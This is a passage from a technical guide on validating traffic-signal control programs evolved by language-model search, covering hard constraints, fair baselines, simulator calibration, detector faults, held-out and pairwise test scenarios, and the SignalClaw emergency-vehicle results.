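The team can treat a requirement as a hard constraint if no improvement in traffic flow would justify breaking it. For example, no reduction in delay justifies a yellow too short for drivers to stop, so the yellow time is a hard constraint. The same applies to red clearance, minimum greens, pedestrian crossing time, the ban on conflicting greens, an agency's maximum cycle length and the longest time any movement may go without a green.

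The safest way to enforce a hard constraint is to give the program no control over it, as EvoSignal does with its yellow time and its four conflict-free phases. Protecting only the value of a limit may not be enough. EvolveSignal's minimum greens are constants outside the editable block, but the line that applies them is inside it, so an edit could delete that line. The evaluator should therefore check every finished timing plan or phase command against the limits, and a runtime guard should enforce the same limits on the street.

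Papers differ on what to do with a program that breaks a limit. Poudel and colleagues mark it invalid, so that it cannot appear to score well. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends a low score instead of a zero, because a failed program may contain a good idea. In one search, a candidate that ran past the 600-second time limit became the best program of the run after it was repaired. A search can meet both aims by keeping a failed program as a possible parent but never allowing it to be the winner. A penalty alone is too weak to enforce a physical limit. The steel-rolling program that Siboni and colleagues evolved exceeded its mill's limits despite a penalty for doing so.

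Score terms are for quantities the agency is willing to trade against each other. It might, for example, accept a little more delay in return for fewer stops. A short list of terms is easier to check, since each added term needs a weight that somebody has to justify. Cheng and colleagues had only two aims in their load-balancing project, an even load and a fast program, and still struggled to decide how much each should count.

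Everything else that matters can go in a report on each finalist, without influencing the search. For a signal, that might include the longest wait on each movement, the wait that 5 percent of drivers exceed, pedestrian and bus delay, and results for each approach. The report should also include how often fixed code corrected the program. For example, if a program relies on EvoSignal to replace invalid priorities, it has a fault that someone should investigate.

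The team should write down a pass mark for each reported measure before the search starts. Otherwise they could easily see a 101-second pedestrian wait next to a 20 percent cut in vehicle delay and decide that 101 seconds is fine. Rerunning the search until the measures look good also makes them less useful as an independent check.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A new program and its baseline should work under the same limits. Wang and colleagues set out to improve a simple, familiar method and say they did not aim to compare it with every alternative, but their results still allow a fairer comparison. With the cap at 240 seconds, the initial program has 84.01 seconds of delay and 0.70 stops per vehicle. Compared with that version, the evolved program reduces delay by 12.7 percent and stops by 10 percent, well below the headline reductions of 20.1 and 47.1 percent.

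If an agency insists on a 130-second limit, the evolved program loses its advantage, scoring 0.4812 against the initial program's 0.4893. A new search under that limit might find a better program, but the agency would have to run the search to find out.

The baseline also needs the tuning an engineer would normally give it. For a fixed-time signal, that means trying a range of cycle lengths and green splits in the same simulator, on the same traffic. In one case in *Barbarians at the Gate*, 200 iterations of evolution on a method for compressing AI models only adjusted the numbers in a hand-written formula. The result needed 2.49 bits per stored value, compared with 2.50 for the best setting from an ordinary parameter sweep. If the agency plans to replace a working signal, the comparison should also include its current timing plan.

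The initial program may account for most of the winning program's score. Poudel and colleagues report that their final method scored about 91.2 before its last search began, and that the search added about 0.2. A simpler method might also have done as well. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that asking a model for many independent programs can often match an evolutionary search at a fraction of the cost. This matters more for a team's search budget than for the safety of the winning program. Even so, a vendor who credits a gain to evolution should be able to show the score of the program the search started from, and the score of the old controller under the new limits.

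## Checking that the simulator can support the claim

Every traffic score discussed so far came from a simulator, and the choice of simulator can change the score greatly. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same fixed-time plan for a Hangzhou junction in two open-source simulators. The average trip took 552 seconds in CityFlow, which *EvoSignal* used for its search, and 277 seconds in SUMO. The plan reads no sensors, so the difference must come from how the simulators move traffic. With a neural controller, the average trip took about 114 seconds in both. The controller therefore cut the average trip time by 79 percent in CityFlow and 59 percent in SUMO, compared with the fixed-time plan.

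### What a traffic simulator computes

SUMO and CityFlow are microscopic simulators, which means that they track every vehicle separately. At each time step, often one second, the simulator updates each vehicle's speed, lane and position. SUMO's default car-following rule comes from the physicist Stefan Krauss, and CityFlow uses a modified version. A driver goes as fast as the speed limit and the car's acceleration allow, provided the car could still stop if the one ahead braked:

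vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ g + u²/(2b)

Here v is the driver's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, and b is the braking rate. The gap g excludes the space that drivers leave when standing still, and τ is the time gap they keep. With a stationary car 20 metres ahead, a τ of 1 second and braking at 4.5 m/s², the highest allowed speed is 9.6 m/s. In the snow setting that Al Rafi and colleagues use, with a τ of 1.5 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², it falls to 5.8 m/s.

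A second rule moves a car to another lane if the gap is big enough and the car either needs that lane for its next turn or could go faster there. CityFlow can run with lane changing switched off, so a validator should check this setting in the configuration file. A red light works like a stationary obstacle at the stop line. On yellow, drivers stop if they can brake in time.

A traffic simulator includes distracted drivers and double-parked cars only if the modeller adds them. Many studies also leave out everyone who isn't in a car. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in real traffic signals, cites a survey of 160 papers, only one of which accounted for pedestrians. The review also notes that CityFlow runs about 20 times faster than SUMO by leaving out a lot of detail.

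Some simulator settings can hide a failure. By default, SUMO removes a vehicle that has been stuck for 300 seconds and puts it back further along its route, which can clear a jam that the controller caused. The evaluator should count these removals.

### Calibration and validation

Calibration means adjusting the simulator until it behaves like the real junction, and validation means then checking it against data not used in the adjustment.

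A few driving parameters have a large effect on how many cars a simulated lane can carry. In the standard SUMO settings of *Sim2Signal*, cars are 4.3 metres long, stop half a metre apart and keep a time gap of 1 second. At the speed limit of 13.39 m/s, each lane can carry about 2,650 cars an hour under the Krauss rule. In the study's "light load" setting, with longer cars and larger gaps, the figure is about 1,750. The US *Highway Capacity Manual* starts from a base value of 1,900 cars an hour per lane.

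If an engineer uses the higher figure when the lower one is correct, a junction whose true load is Y = 0.91 will appear to have a load of Y = 0.60. With 16 seconds of lost time, Webster's formula then gives a cycle of 72.5 seconds instead of more than five minutes. Evolved code can contain the same kind of error in its constants. Gu and colleagues' search found a rule that reacts when the outgoing lane holds more than 12 cars. A 100-metre lane holds 20 stationary cars with the first set of parameters and 13 with the second, so such a rule would react at very different levels of congestion.

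A reasonable procedure is:

1. Collect turning counts, travel times, queue lengths and a log of the signal's actual timings over several ordinary days. Set some of the days aside.
2. Correct the road layout and the demand. Then adjust time gaps, spacing and acceleration until simulated cars leave the stop line at the measured rate.
3. Adjust speeds and lane choice until travel times match, averaging over several random seeds.
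4. Freeze the parameters and simulate the days set aside.

The most useful test days are those when the signal ran a different timing plan. A new controller will change the timings, so the simulator has to predict the effect of a change as well as reproduce an ordinary day. An agency that has retimed the junction before may already have data from such days.

Engineers often compare hourly flows with the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers:

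GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

M is the modelled flow and C is the count. With M = 1,100 and C = 1,000, GEH is about 3.1. The same 10 percent error on a count of 100 gives about 1.0, because GEH allows for small flows varying more in percentage terms. The UK Department for Transport's guidance for highway models recommends a GEH below 5 on more than 85 percent of counts, and journey times within 15 percent of the surveyed time, or within one minute if that is larger, on more than 85 percent of routes. FHWA's 2019 guidelines for microsimulation instead recommend comparing the simulated profile over time with the variation between real days.

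Passing the GEH test is fairly weak evidence for a signal controller. The neglected left turn in Wang and colleagues' junction carries about 170 vehicles an hour, and a model that sent 240 there would still pass. Flows are also a poor measure of delay. If every car eventually gets through, the hourly count is the same whether each one waited ten seconds or a minute, so the travel times and queues matter too.

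Published studies often complete only part of this procedure. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses real hourly counts and the real layout of a junction in Kuwait, but leaves several driving parameters at their defaults. The paper reports that the field data needed to compare simulated queues, delays and discharge rates with real ones were not available. The word "calibrated" can also be misleading. Al Rafi and colleagues calibrated their ten networks so that CityFlow and SUMO would agree with each other, which doesn't establish that either simulator matches real traffic.

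Even a well-calibrated model may be too coarse to confirm a small gain. In the scenario used for the search, the default program in *EvoSignal* shortened the average trip by 1.4 percent compared with max-pressure control, while the UK guidance allows errors of up to 15 percent. Some of the error will cancel because both controllers run in the same model, but some may remain.

### A simulation without crashes

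SUMO's car-following rule lets drivers choose only speeds from which they can stop. Al Rafi and colleagues point out that SUMO traffic is collision-free by construction and that conflicts at a junction end in emergency stops. Even a controller with a dangerously short yellow light could therefore produce a crash-free run, so such a run is no evidence about crash risk.

Researchers use surrogate safety measures instead, which count near misses. The most common is time to collision, the time until a car would hit the one ahead if neither changed speed:

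TTC = d / (v − u)

d is the distance between the bumpers. A car doing 13 m/s, 10 metres behind one doing 5 m/s, has a TTC of 1.25 seconds. To extract conflicts, a script reads the position and speed of each vehicle at each step, finds the vehicle ahead and calculates the TTC. Al Rafi and colleagues count a conflict when it falls below 1.5 seconds, at most once per vehicle in each run.

Their count covers only rear-end conflicts, so it would miss a left-turning car cutting across oncoming traffic. For crossing paths, analysts can use post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Both measures need short time steps. A one-second step is too coarse for a 1.5-second threshold, because a car at 13 m/s travels 13 metres in that time.

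Simulated conflicts predict crashes only moderately well. In 2008, FHWA tested its Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, software that extracts conflicts from simulated trajectories, against crash records from 83 signalised junctions. The simulated conflicts explained about 41 percent of the variation in crashes between junctions, while a model based on traffic volume explained 68 percent. A rise in conflicts is a good reason to investigate a new controller, but a fall doesn't establish that the controller is safer.

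A controller can also lower its conflict count by holding traffic back, because cars in a queue rarely run into each other. At a Cologne junction, Al Rafi and colleagues trained a neural controller on a score that gave conflicts four times the weight of queues. It served 1,001 vehicles in an hour, compared with 1,994 under the ordinary neural controller, and the average trip rose from 55 to 371 seconds. A validation report should therefore give both the number of vehicles served and the conflicts per vehicle served.

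### Replaying the program in a second simulator

An engineer can cheaply repeat Keblawi and Toledo's check by running the finished program, unchanged, in a second simulator.

*Sim2Signal* shows how much the ranking of neural controllers can depend on the simulator. After calibration, average trip times in the simulators CityFlow and SUMO still differed by 0.3 to 19.3 seconds. On a 16-junction Hangzhou network, the PressLight controller's average trip time was 5.9 seconds shorter than the DQN controller's in CityFlow but 8.0 seconds longer in SUMO. Their order reversed on four of the ten networks, although some of the margins were tiny.

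The default program in *EvoSignal* beats max-pressure control on trip time by a small margin that could easily disappear in a different simulator. Its 23 percent cut in waiting time is more likely to remain, though someone would have to test this.

For a fair replay, the engineer matches the road layout, departures, yellow time and decision interval, and runs the baselines as well as the evolved program. The inputs must also be defined the same way in both simulators. If one counts a car as waiting below 0.1 m/s and the other uses a higher speed, the program will receive different queue counts for the same traffic. If the gain over the baselines shrinks, the rate at which cars leave the stop line and the number that fit in a lane are good things to check first.

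CityFlow and SUMO may share errors because both use versions of the Krauss car-following rule. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a simulator that uses a different car-following model.

### Testing with faulty detectors and late commands

Evolved programs usually get better information in simulation than a roadside cabinet could provide. In *SignalClaw* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the evolved code reads the number of vehicles in each lane, the number standing still and the average spacing directly from SUMO. The simulator also identifies approaching emergency vehicles, so the system achieved its emergency delays of 11.2 to 18.5 seconds with near-perfect detection.

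Real detectors provide much less data than a simulator can. According to Al Rafi and colleagues, wire loops cover from a few metres to about 35 metres of road, and video detectors reach roughly 60. They also cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops in which a quarter produced no data and the rest missed 29 percent of their measurements on average. Chen and colleagues report that video detectors lose accuracy at night and in bad weather.

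To test for this, an engineer adds code between the simulator and the control program to remove, delay or distort readings. The evaluator must still score the program from the true record. In one *Sim2Signal* run with many dead detectors, the average trip took 1,275 seconds while the reported average queue was zero. The queue figure probably came from the dead detectors.

The following results are average trip times, in seconds, for a 16-junction network in Tempe, Arizona. The max-pressure column is the most useful one for evolved code, because max-pressure control is also an explicit rule that reads traffic counts.

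| Condition in SUMO | Neural controller (DQN) | Max-pressure | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 82 | 100 (in CityFlow) | 133 |
| Random error in readings, standard deviation 10 | 240 | 95 | 133 |
| Each detector has a 5% chance of being dead | 86 | 101 | 133 |
| Each detector has a 50% chance of being dead | 324 | 226 | 133 |
| Detectors see only the last 50 m | 281 | 262 | 133 |
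| Detectors see only the last 20 m | 670 | 368 | 133 |
| Commands take effect 20 s late | 554 | 582 | not tested |
| Driving in snow | 142 | 160 | 162 |

With detectors that have a range of 50 metres, both responsive controllers do much worse than a plan that uses no detectors. An agency should therefore find out what its detectors can measure before it pays for a search, and give the candidate programs only those measurements.

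A single dead detector can disrupt traffic. On a three-junction network in Cologne, trips under max-pressure control averaged 69 seconds in CityFlow with full information. In SUMO, when each detector had a 5 percent chance of being dead, they averaged 1,257 seconds, compared with 169 under the fixed-time plan. A dead detector in these tests always reports zero, so the rule counts no queue in that lane and may never give it a green. Al Rafi and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed, so the result shows that such delays can happen but not how often.

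The default program in *EvoSignal* gives neglected phases a bonus, but the bonus depends partly on the measured queue, so it may do little for a lane whose faulty detector reports no vehicles. Engineers should also test the opposite fault, a detector that always reports a waiting vehicle.

Late commands hurt max-pressure control about as much as they hurt the neural controller, because the queues have changed by the time the light turns green. The tested delays of 20 to 60 seconds represent signals that show drivers a countdown before changing. Other junctions may respond much faster, so the team should measure the delay at its own junctions. Programs that share data between junctions also need tests with late and missing messages. Chen and colleagues report that unreliable connections were a major complaint among agencies.

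### Which findings apply to evolved code

In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning signal controller in use on a street. Later research has mostly measured the gap between simulation and reality by treating one simulator as reality, as *Sim2Signal* does with SUMO. The true gap could be smaller or larger, and only field measurements can show which.

Short detection zones, dead detectors, late commands and changes in driving affect max-pressure control as well as neural networks, so they are likely to affect evolved code too. Some of the worst failures seem specific to neural networks. At a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, random errors with a standard deviation of 5 raised the average trip to 1,107 seconds under the DQN controller, compared with 130 seconds under max-pressure control. A network can respond unpredictably to readings unlike those in its training, whereas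 max-pressure control only adds and subtracts queues.

Evolved code probably falls between the two. Its rules are explicit, but the search tuned its constants and thresholds to one simulator. Good results for max-pressure control therefore do not remove the need to test the evolved program itself.

Most of the 18 remedies that Al Rafi and colleagues tested involve retraining a neural network, so they don't transfer directly to evolved programs. Their results may still be useful, because methods that estimated the missing information, such as the true count behind a bad reading, tended to do better than methods that trained the controller to ignore the error. Ordinary code can make such estimates too. Chen and colleagues describe how SURTRAC, an adaptive system already used on real streets, compares counts from detectors at the stop line and further back to correct queue estimates that look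 too low. Its designers worried less about overestimates, which only give the system some spare time.

Restrictions on phase order apply to any controller. The programs in *EvoSignal* can jump to any of four phases, but many US controllers use a ring-and-barrier structure that restricts which phases can run together or follow one another. In *Sim2Signal*, the stricter versions of these rules blocked about 43 percent of phase changes, and the signal stayed in its current phase. A replay should include the agency's own rules. Such rules don't necessarily eliminate the gain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) trained a neural controller within a full eight-phase ring-and-barrier structure and found 11 to 32 percent less delay than under optimised actuated control, though this was also in simulation.

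## Choosing scenarios the search has not seen

Even an accurate simulator only gives results for the traffic it is given. The default search in EvoSignal used a single hour of Jinan traffic, with perfect vehicle counts and no breakdowns or ambulances. A program may score well because it controls traffic well, or because its constants happen to suit that hour. A validator can't tell which from the search score, so they need to test the program on other scenarios.

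Outside traffic control, *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five rules that language models had evolved for packing items into bins, using 6,064 problems from 12 collections. *MOSAIC* (2026), a later study of evolved rules, cites this kind of benchmarking as evidence that such rules generalise poorly beyond the problems used to evolve them. In published traffic results, evolved programs generalise better than this to ordinary demand, but much worse to extreme demand.

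### Listing what can vary

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) notes that simulated tests often assume stable traffic, without incidents, sensor errors or drivers changing route. A team can avoid this by writing down everything that varies at its own junction, with a few values for each factor. The list might look like this:

| What varies | Example values |
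|---|---|
| Demand level | quiet hour; ordinary peak; busiest recorded peak |
| Main direction | balanced; north–south; east–west |
| Road network | normal; one approach closed; diverted traffic |
| Time of day | steady midday flow; gradual morning peak; surge after a match |
| Weather | dry; rain; snow |
| Incidents | none; breakdown in a lane; blocked exit road |
| Priority vehicles | none; buses; an ambulance |
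| Pedestrians | few; school closing time; someone waiting every cycle |
| Detectors | all working; one dead; one stuck on |

The team should also check that each limit on its list has a scenario that tests it. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) treats coverage of requirements as a separate criterion from coverage of scenarios. A limit on the longest wait, for example, needs a scenario with one car on a side street and continuous heavy traffic on the main road, which an ordinary peak hour may never produce.

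### Search, selection and final-test scenarios

A reasonable procedure is:

1. List the factors and values before the search starts. Use at least a year of the junction's records, so that the list includes winter, school holidays and match days.
2. Give the search several scenarios with clearly different demand patterns.
3. Keep a separate group of selection scenarios. When the search ends, run the ten or so best programs on them and choose one.
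4. Keep the final-test scenarios away from the developers. Run the chosen program and the baselines on them once.
5. Run stress scenarios separately. Judge the program on whether it stays within its limits and recovers afterwards, because no controller can keep waits short when demand exceeds capacity.

Only the final-test scenarios are fully held out, since the selection scenarios help decide which program is chosen. If that program fails the final test and the team changes it, the final-test scenarios have influenced the program too, so the next version needs new ones. It is also better to assign whole days to each group than to shuffle individual hours, because neighbouring hours of the same day are so alike that testing on one after searching on the other shows little about how the program handles unfamiliar traffic.

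Final-test scenarios also have to differ enough from the search scenarios. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* measured this difference with a dissimilarity index, which compares two tables of flows between origins and destinations and equals 0 when the traffic patterns are identical. The study trained one neural controller on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C.

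On a new pattern with a dissimilarity of 0.216 from pattern A, the controller trained only on A and the controller trained on three patterns both beat actuated control on most movements. On pattern D, with a dissimilarity of 0.603 from A, the controller trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound through traffic and left turns. The controller trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements, and the broader training had only slightly worsened its performance on A. But D was also closer to that controller's training patterns, because its dissimilarity from B is only 0.349. A validation report should therefore give the dissimilarity between each test pattern and the nearest pattern used in the search.

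These were neural controllers, but evolved programs also have constants tuned to their search scenarios, so the same result is likely. The study also retuned the actuated baseline for each test pattern, which keeps the comparison fair.

The study kept demand between 0.5 and 1.05 times capacity because controllers behave alike in light traffic, where minimum greens dominate, and in very heavy traffic, where most phases run to their maximum green. This range suits a comparison of controllers better than a validation, because a program without a maximum green has no such limit in very heavy traffic. A validator should therefore test above the range as well.

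### Covering combinations

Nine factors with three values each give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. Running every combination with ten random seeds would take nearly 200,000 simulated hours per controller. Pairwise testing takes far fewer because it only requires each value of a factor to appear at least once with each value of every other factor.

Four of the factors are enough to show how it works. They have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs to cover. Each test covers six of them, one for each choice of two factors. Nine tests are therefore the minimum, and these nine are sufficient:

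| Test | Demand | Main direction | Detectors | Priority vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet | balanced | working | none |
| 2 | quiet | north–south | one dead | bus |
| 3 | quiet | east–west | one stuck on | ambulance |
| 4 | ordinary peak | balanced | one dead | ambulance |
| 5 | ordinary peak | north–south | one stuck on | none |
| 6 | ordinary peak | east–west | working | bus |
| 7 | busiest peak | balanced | one stuck on | bus |
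| 8 | busiest peak | north–south | working | ambulance |
| 9 | busiest peak | east–west | one dead | none |

All nine factors together give 324 pairs, which about 15 tests can cover. The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added but quickly with the number of values, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises using fewer than about ten values per factor. Tools that generate the tests can also leave out impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which nine tests cover all the permitted pairs for four factors.

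Records of past software failures support this method. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the failures studied, and none needed more than six. For one web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that a single value caused about 40 percent of failures and a pair of values another 30 percent. Pairwise tests could miss the rest. The nine tests above never combine the busiest peak, east–west traffic and an ambulance, and they cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Covering every triple takes 27 tests, which is still practical in simulation.

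The argument is weaker for traffic than for a web server, because a jam can depend on the order of events and on exact quantities. The steel-rolling program stalled because of a difference of 0.000015 mm, which a table of three typical thicknesses would almost certainly miss. Each test should therefore draw its exact volumes and times at random within the stated range and run with several random seeds. Some evidence comes from driver-assistance systems, which are closer to traffic control. A NIST-listed study of these systems found that choosing scenarios by the combinations they covered greatly reduced testing while still catching deliberately planted faults.

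A validator can also plant faults in the evolved program. If the validator deletes the rule that helps neglected phases and every test still passes, the test set is too weak.

Another useful check is to record which lines of the program run during the tests. For example, one EvoSignal program lowers a phase's priority only when a road it feeds holds more than 16 vehicles. If no test puts that many vehicles on the road, the rule remains untested. NIST recommends changing the test values or covering larger combinations of them when the tests leave many branches unused.

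The team can also compare the tests with real traffic by converting each hour of the past year into the same factors and counting how many of the observed combinations appear in the test set. This is similar to the approach in NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*. The hourly data are also needed to estimate the benefit of a new controller. A pairwise set gives a snowy evening with a dead detector as much weight as an ordinary Tuesday, so a plain average over the tests is a poor estimate of the benefit in a typical year.

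### Moving EvoSignal's programs between cities

*EvoSignal* tested programs evolved on one hour of traffic in one city by running them, unchanged, on four other hours the search had not seen, including hours in a different city. The table gives each program's rank for travel time, queue length and waiting time, in that order, against the 12 reference controllers. A rank of 1 means no reference controller did better. The "travel-time" programs come from searches that gave most of the weight to travel time and queues.

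| | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the hour | 6,295 | 4,365 | 5,494 | 2,983 | 6,984 |
| Default program, evolved on Jinan 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 5, 5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Travel-time program, evolved on Jinan 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Travel-time program, evolved on Hangzhou 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

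Neither travel-time program ever ranks below third in either city. If the searches had only fitted the programs' constants to one hour of traffic, the programs should have ranked much lower in other scenarios. The Hangzhou program ranks first on all three measures in Jinan 3, which its search did not use, and second on travel time and queues in its own search scenario.

The search scenario still made some difference. On Hangzhou 1, the program evolved on that scenario produced 19 percent less waiting time than the one evolved on Jinan, although their travel times differed by only 0.2 percent.

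Small differences in rank mean little. The Jinan program ties for first in travel time on Jinan 2, at 266.94 seconds, and the Hangzhou program leads on Jinan 3 by about 0.2 seconds. Each evolved program also ran only once per scenario, while the reference figures are averages of three runs.

The two cities are also probably more alike in the simulator than in reality. Every approach has three incoming lanes, every junction uses the same four phases, and the program makes a decision every 30 seconds. The results are good evidence that the programs can handle differences in layout and ordinary demand, but the tests didn't include other phase arrangements, pedestrians, incidents or broken detectors.

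### Extreme demand changes the ranking

*EvoSignal* also reports, in an appendix, tests with artificial traffic in which 24,000 vehicles entered each network in an hour, 3.8 times the demand of Jinan 1 and 3.4 times that of the busier Hangzhou hour. The figures below are in seconds, averaged over the programs from separate search runs.

| Programs | Jinan 1: travel / waiting | Jinan extreme: travel / waiting | Hangzhou extreme: travel / waiting |
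|---|---|---|---|
| Default, from Jinan 1 (3 programs) | 276 / 36 | 855 / 197 | 681 / 81 |
| Travel-time, from Jinan 1 (2 programs) | 272 / 42 | 902 / 333 | 727 / 313 |
| Travel-time, from Hangzhou 1 (3 programs) | 277 / 40 | 815 / 133 | 695 / 104 |
| ShinkaEvolve, from Jinan 1 (3 programs) | 279 / 35 | 823 / 116 | 658 / 59 |

Choosing a program by travel time on Jinan 1, the search scenario, would have meant picking from the group with the longest trips under both extreme demands. Choosing by waiting time would have led to ShinkaEvolve's programs, which also have the shortest waits under both extreme demands. Their trips are the longest of the four groups on Jinan 1 but the shortest in the Hangzhou test.

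The average of 313 seconds also combines two programs with very different results. *EvoSignal* gives the mean waiting time as 312.72 seconds and the standard deviation as 275.91. For two values, the standard deviation is their difference divided by √2, so the waiting times were about 390 seconds apart, at about 118 and 508 seconds. At a typical moment under the worse program, the stationary vehicles had been standing for more than eight minutes on average. On Jinan 1, the same two programs had waiting times within 0.7 seconds of each other.

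The published rules of one of these programs suggest a possible cause. The program gives a bonus of up to 8 points to phases that have not run recently. When the junction is congested, every waiting car adds 0.7 points to its phase, so about a dozen extra cars on another phase can outweigh the maximum bonus. When the road downstream is nearly full, the program also scales down the phase's whole priority, including the bonus, to as little as a tenth. Most roads are full in a severe jam, so a neglected phase could wait a very long time.

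The default program has no such cap, and its bonus grows with the queue. If a phase has ten cars waiting and has not run for 20 decisions, or ten minutes, the default program adds about 38 points (before a scaling that applies equally to every phase), while the travel-time program adds about 3. This difference would explain the results, but nobody has tested it by changing only that rule. *EvoSignal* doesn't report which of the two travel-time programs had the 508-second wait.

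*EvoSignal* also ran each program only once in the extreme tests. It did not run max-pressure control or the other references on this traffic, so it isn't clear whether evolved programs handle it better or worse than existing methods. The tables omit how many vehicles completed their trips. The travel-time programs from Jinan were again the fastest over a simulated day of 58,200 vehicles. The busiest five minutes of that day were no busier than those of an ordinary peak.

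There are no results between the ordinary peak and 3.4 times that demand, so nobody knows at what point the worse program breaks down. A team can find this point by raising demand in steps, perhaps to 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the busiest recorded peak, and noting when the longest wait rises sharply. An agency could fairly object that its roads will never reach 3.4 times their peak demand, but a nearby road closure could plausibly produce the lower steps.

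### Searching for failures

A fixed test set finds failures only in conditions that somebody thought of. An adaptive search looks for others, using the results of each test to choose the next. The engineer describes a scenario as a list of numbers, such as the volume on each approach, the time of a surge and the detector that fails. A script runs several random scenarios, keeps those with the worst results, changes them slightly and runs them again. This is the same kind of loop that produced the program, but it changes the scenarios instead of the program.

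The script is more useful if it measures failure by how much worse the evolved program does than the baseline, with every volume held within a plausible range. If it looks only for the longest delay, it will fill the roads with cars until any controller fails. *Beyond the Hype* did something similar for bin packing, evolving new problems on which one rule beat the others, to map where each was strong. For the two travel-time programs from Jinan, a search for scenarios in which their waiting times diverge could have revealed the weakness without anyone guessing that extreme demand was the trigger.

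*MOSAIC* evolves the problems and the programs together, so that each new program is tested on problems chosen to be hard. This could produce sturdier controllers, but the search has then seen those problems, so the final test still needs different ones. The team should save every scenario that causes a failure and rerun it on later versions. If a search for failures finds none, the report should state how many scenarios the search tried and within what limits, because a short search can easily miss a rare failure.

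Sometimes the tests show that no single program does well everywhere. *EoH-S* (2025) evolves a small set of complementary programs so that at least one does well on each problem. Such a set also needs a method for choosing which program to use, and the validator has to test that method as well as the programs. SignalClaw is the most developed example of this approach in traffic control.

### SignalClaw's programs for ambulances, buses and breakdowns

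Lei and colleagues evolved a program for normal traffic on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, using three demand patterns, then tested it on versions of those patterns with demand shifted by 15 percent. Average delay rose 10 percent, from 8.3 to 9.1 seconds. Under max-pressure control, which they had not tuned to the original patterns, it rose 7 percent, so most of the program's increase probably came from harder traffic, and at most a little from overfitting. On each shifted pattern, the evolved program came second to either a neural controller or π-Light.

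A 15 percent shift is a mild test, since Jinan 2 in *EvoSignal* has 31 percent fewer vehicles than Jinan 1. A controller can also perform poorly even if its results change little. In *SIGMA* (2026), another simulation study, a 20 percent change in demand raised waiting times for emergency vehicles by about 16 percent under a neural controller and only 2 percent under a fixed-time plan. Yet in the SignalClaw tests, a fixed-time plan delayed ambulances by more than 350 seconds.

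SignalClaw has separate programs for unusual events. At every junction, a detector checks for an ambulance within 200 metres, a vehicle stopped for more than 120 seconds for some reason other than a red light, a bus on any approach, or an unusually long queue. A dispatcher then chooses which program to run using a fixed order of priority: emergency, incident, bus, congestion, normal. The search cannot change this order, so an ambulance always takes precedence over a bus. The design needs one program for each type of event instead of one for every combination.

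Lei and colleagues evolved the emergency, incident and bus programs and wrote the congestion program by hand. The test scenarios add an ambulance every 300 or 120 seconds, 40 or 120 buses an hour, or a breakdown that blocks one lane for five minutes. A final scenario combines ambulances with a breakdown. The search used the other scenarios to evolve the first three programs, so only the combined scenario tests them under new conditions.

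Lei and colleagues report that programs evolved in isolation fail catastrophically once the dispatcher uses them, but give no figures for these failures. A plausible explanation is that a bus program evolved alone learns to manage all traffic, whereas the dispatcher runs it only while a bus is approaching and then hands control back to the normal program. Lei and colleagues therefore scored each candidate inside the complete system, with the other programs held fixed. A validator should test programs in the same way, and repeat the event tests if the normal program is later replaced.

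### Comparing like with like

SignalClaw's main result is a 65 to 85 percent reduction in ambulance delay compared with max-pressure control. But max-pressure control and the other baselines could not detect ambulances. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this and added a fairer comparison, which gives max-pressure control the same detector and dispatcher, plus a handwritten preemption rule that immediately switches to the phase serving an approaching ambulance. In each cell below, the first figure is for an ambulance every 300 seconds and the second for one every 120 seconds.

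| Controller | Ambulance delay (s) | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural controller (DQN), no event detection | 78.5 / 95.3 | 11.3 / 12.1 |
| π-Light, no event detection | 55.2 / 78.5 | 9.8 / 10.5 |
| Max-pressure, no event detection | 42.3 / 72.3 | 14.2 / 15.1 |
| SignalClaw | 14.7 / 11.2 | 11.5 / 12.3 |
| Max-pressure with handwritten preemption | 0.8 / 0.5 | 14.8 / 17.2 |

The handwritten rule almost eliminates ambulance delay, but its average delay is 28 to 40 percent higher than SignalClaw's. Most of this gap exists without preemption, although Lei and colleagues attribute it to crude preemption. Max-pressure control alone averages 14.2 and 15.1 seconds in the two scenarios, and the rule adds only 0.6 seconds in one and 2.1 in the other.

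Lei and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of using the evolved program for normal traffic and the handwritten rule for ambulances. This combination might well achieve near-zero ambulance delay and an average close to SignalClaw's. An agency should ask for the results of such a test before it accepts an evolved emergency program.

In the published code, when an ambulance is 150 metres away, the emergency program adds 500 points for each lane connection in the ambulance's phase, compared with 2 points for each waiting car elsewhere. It should therefore act almost exactly like the handwritten rule, so it isn't clear why ambulances waited 11 to 14 seconds longer.

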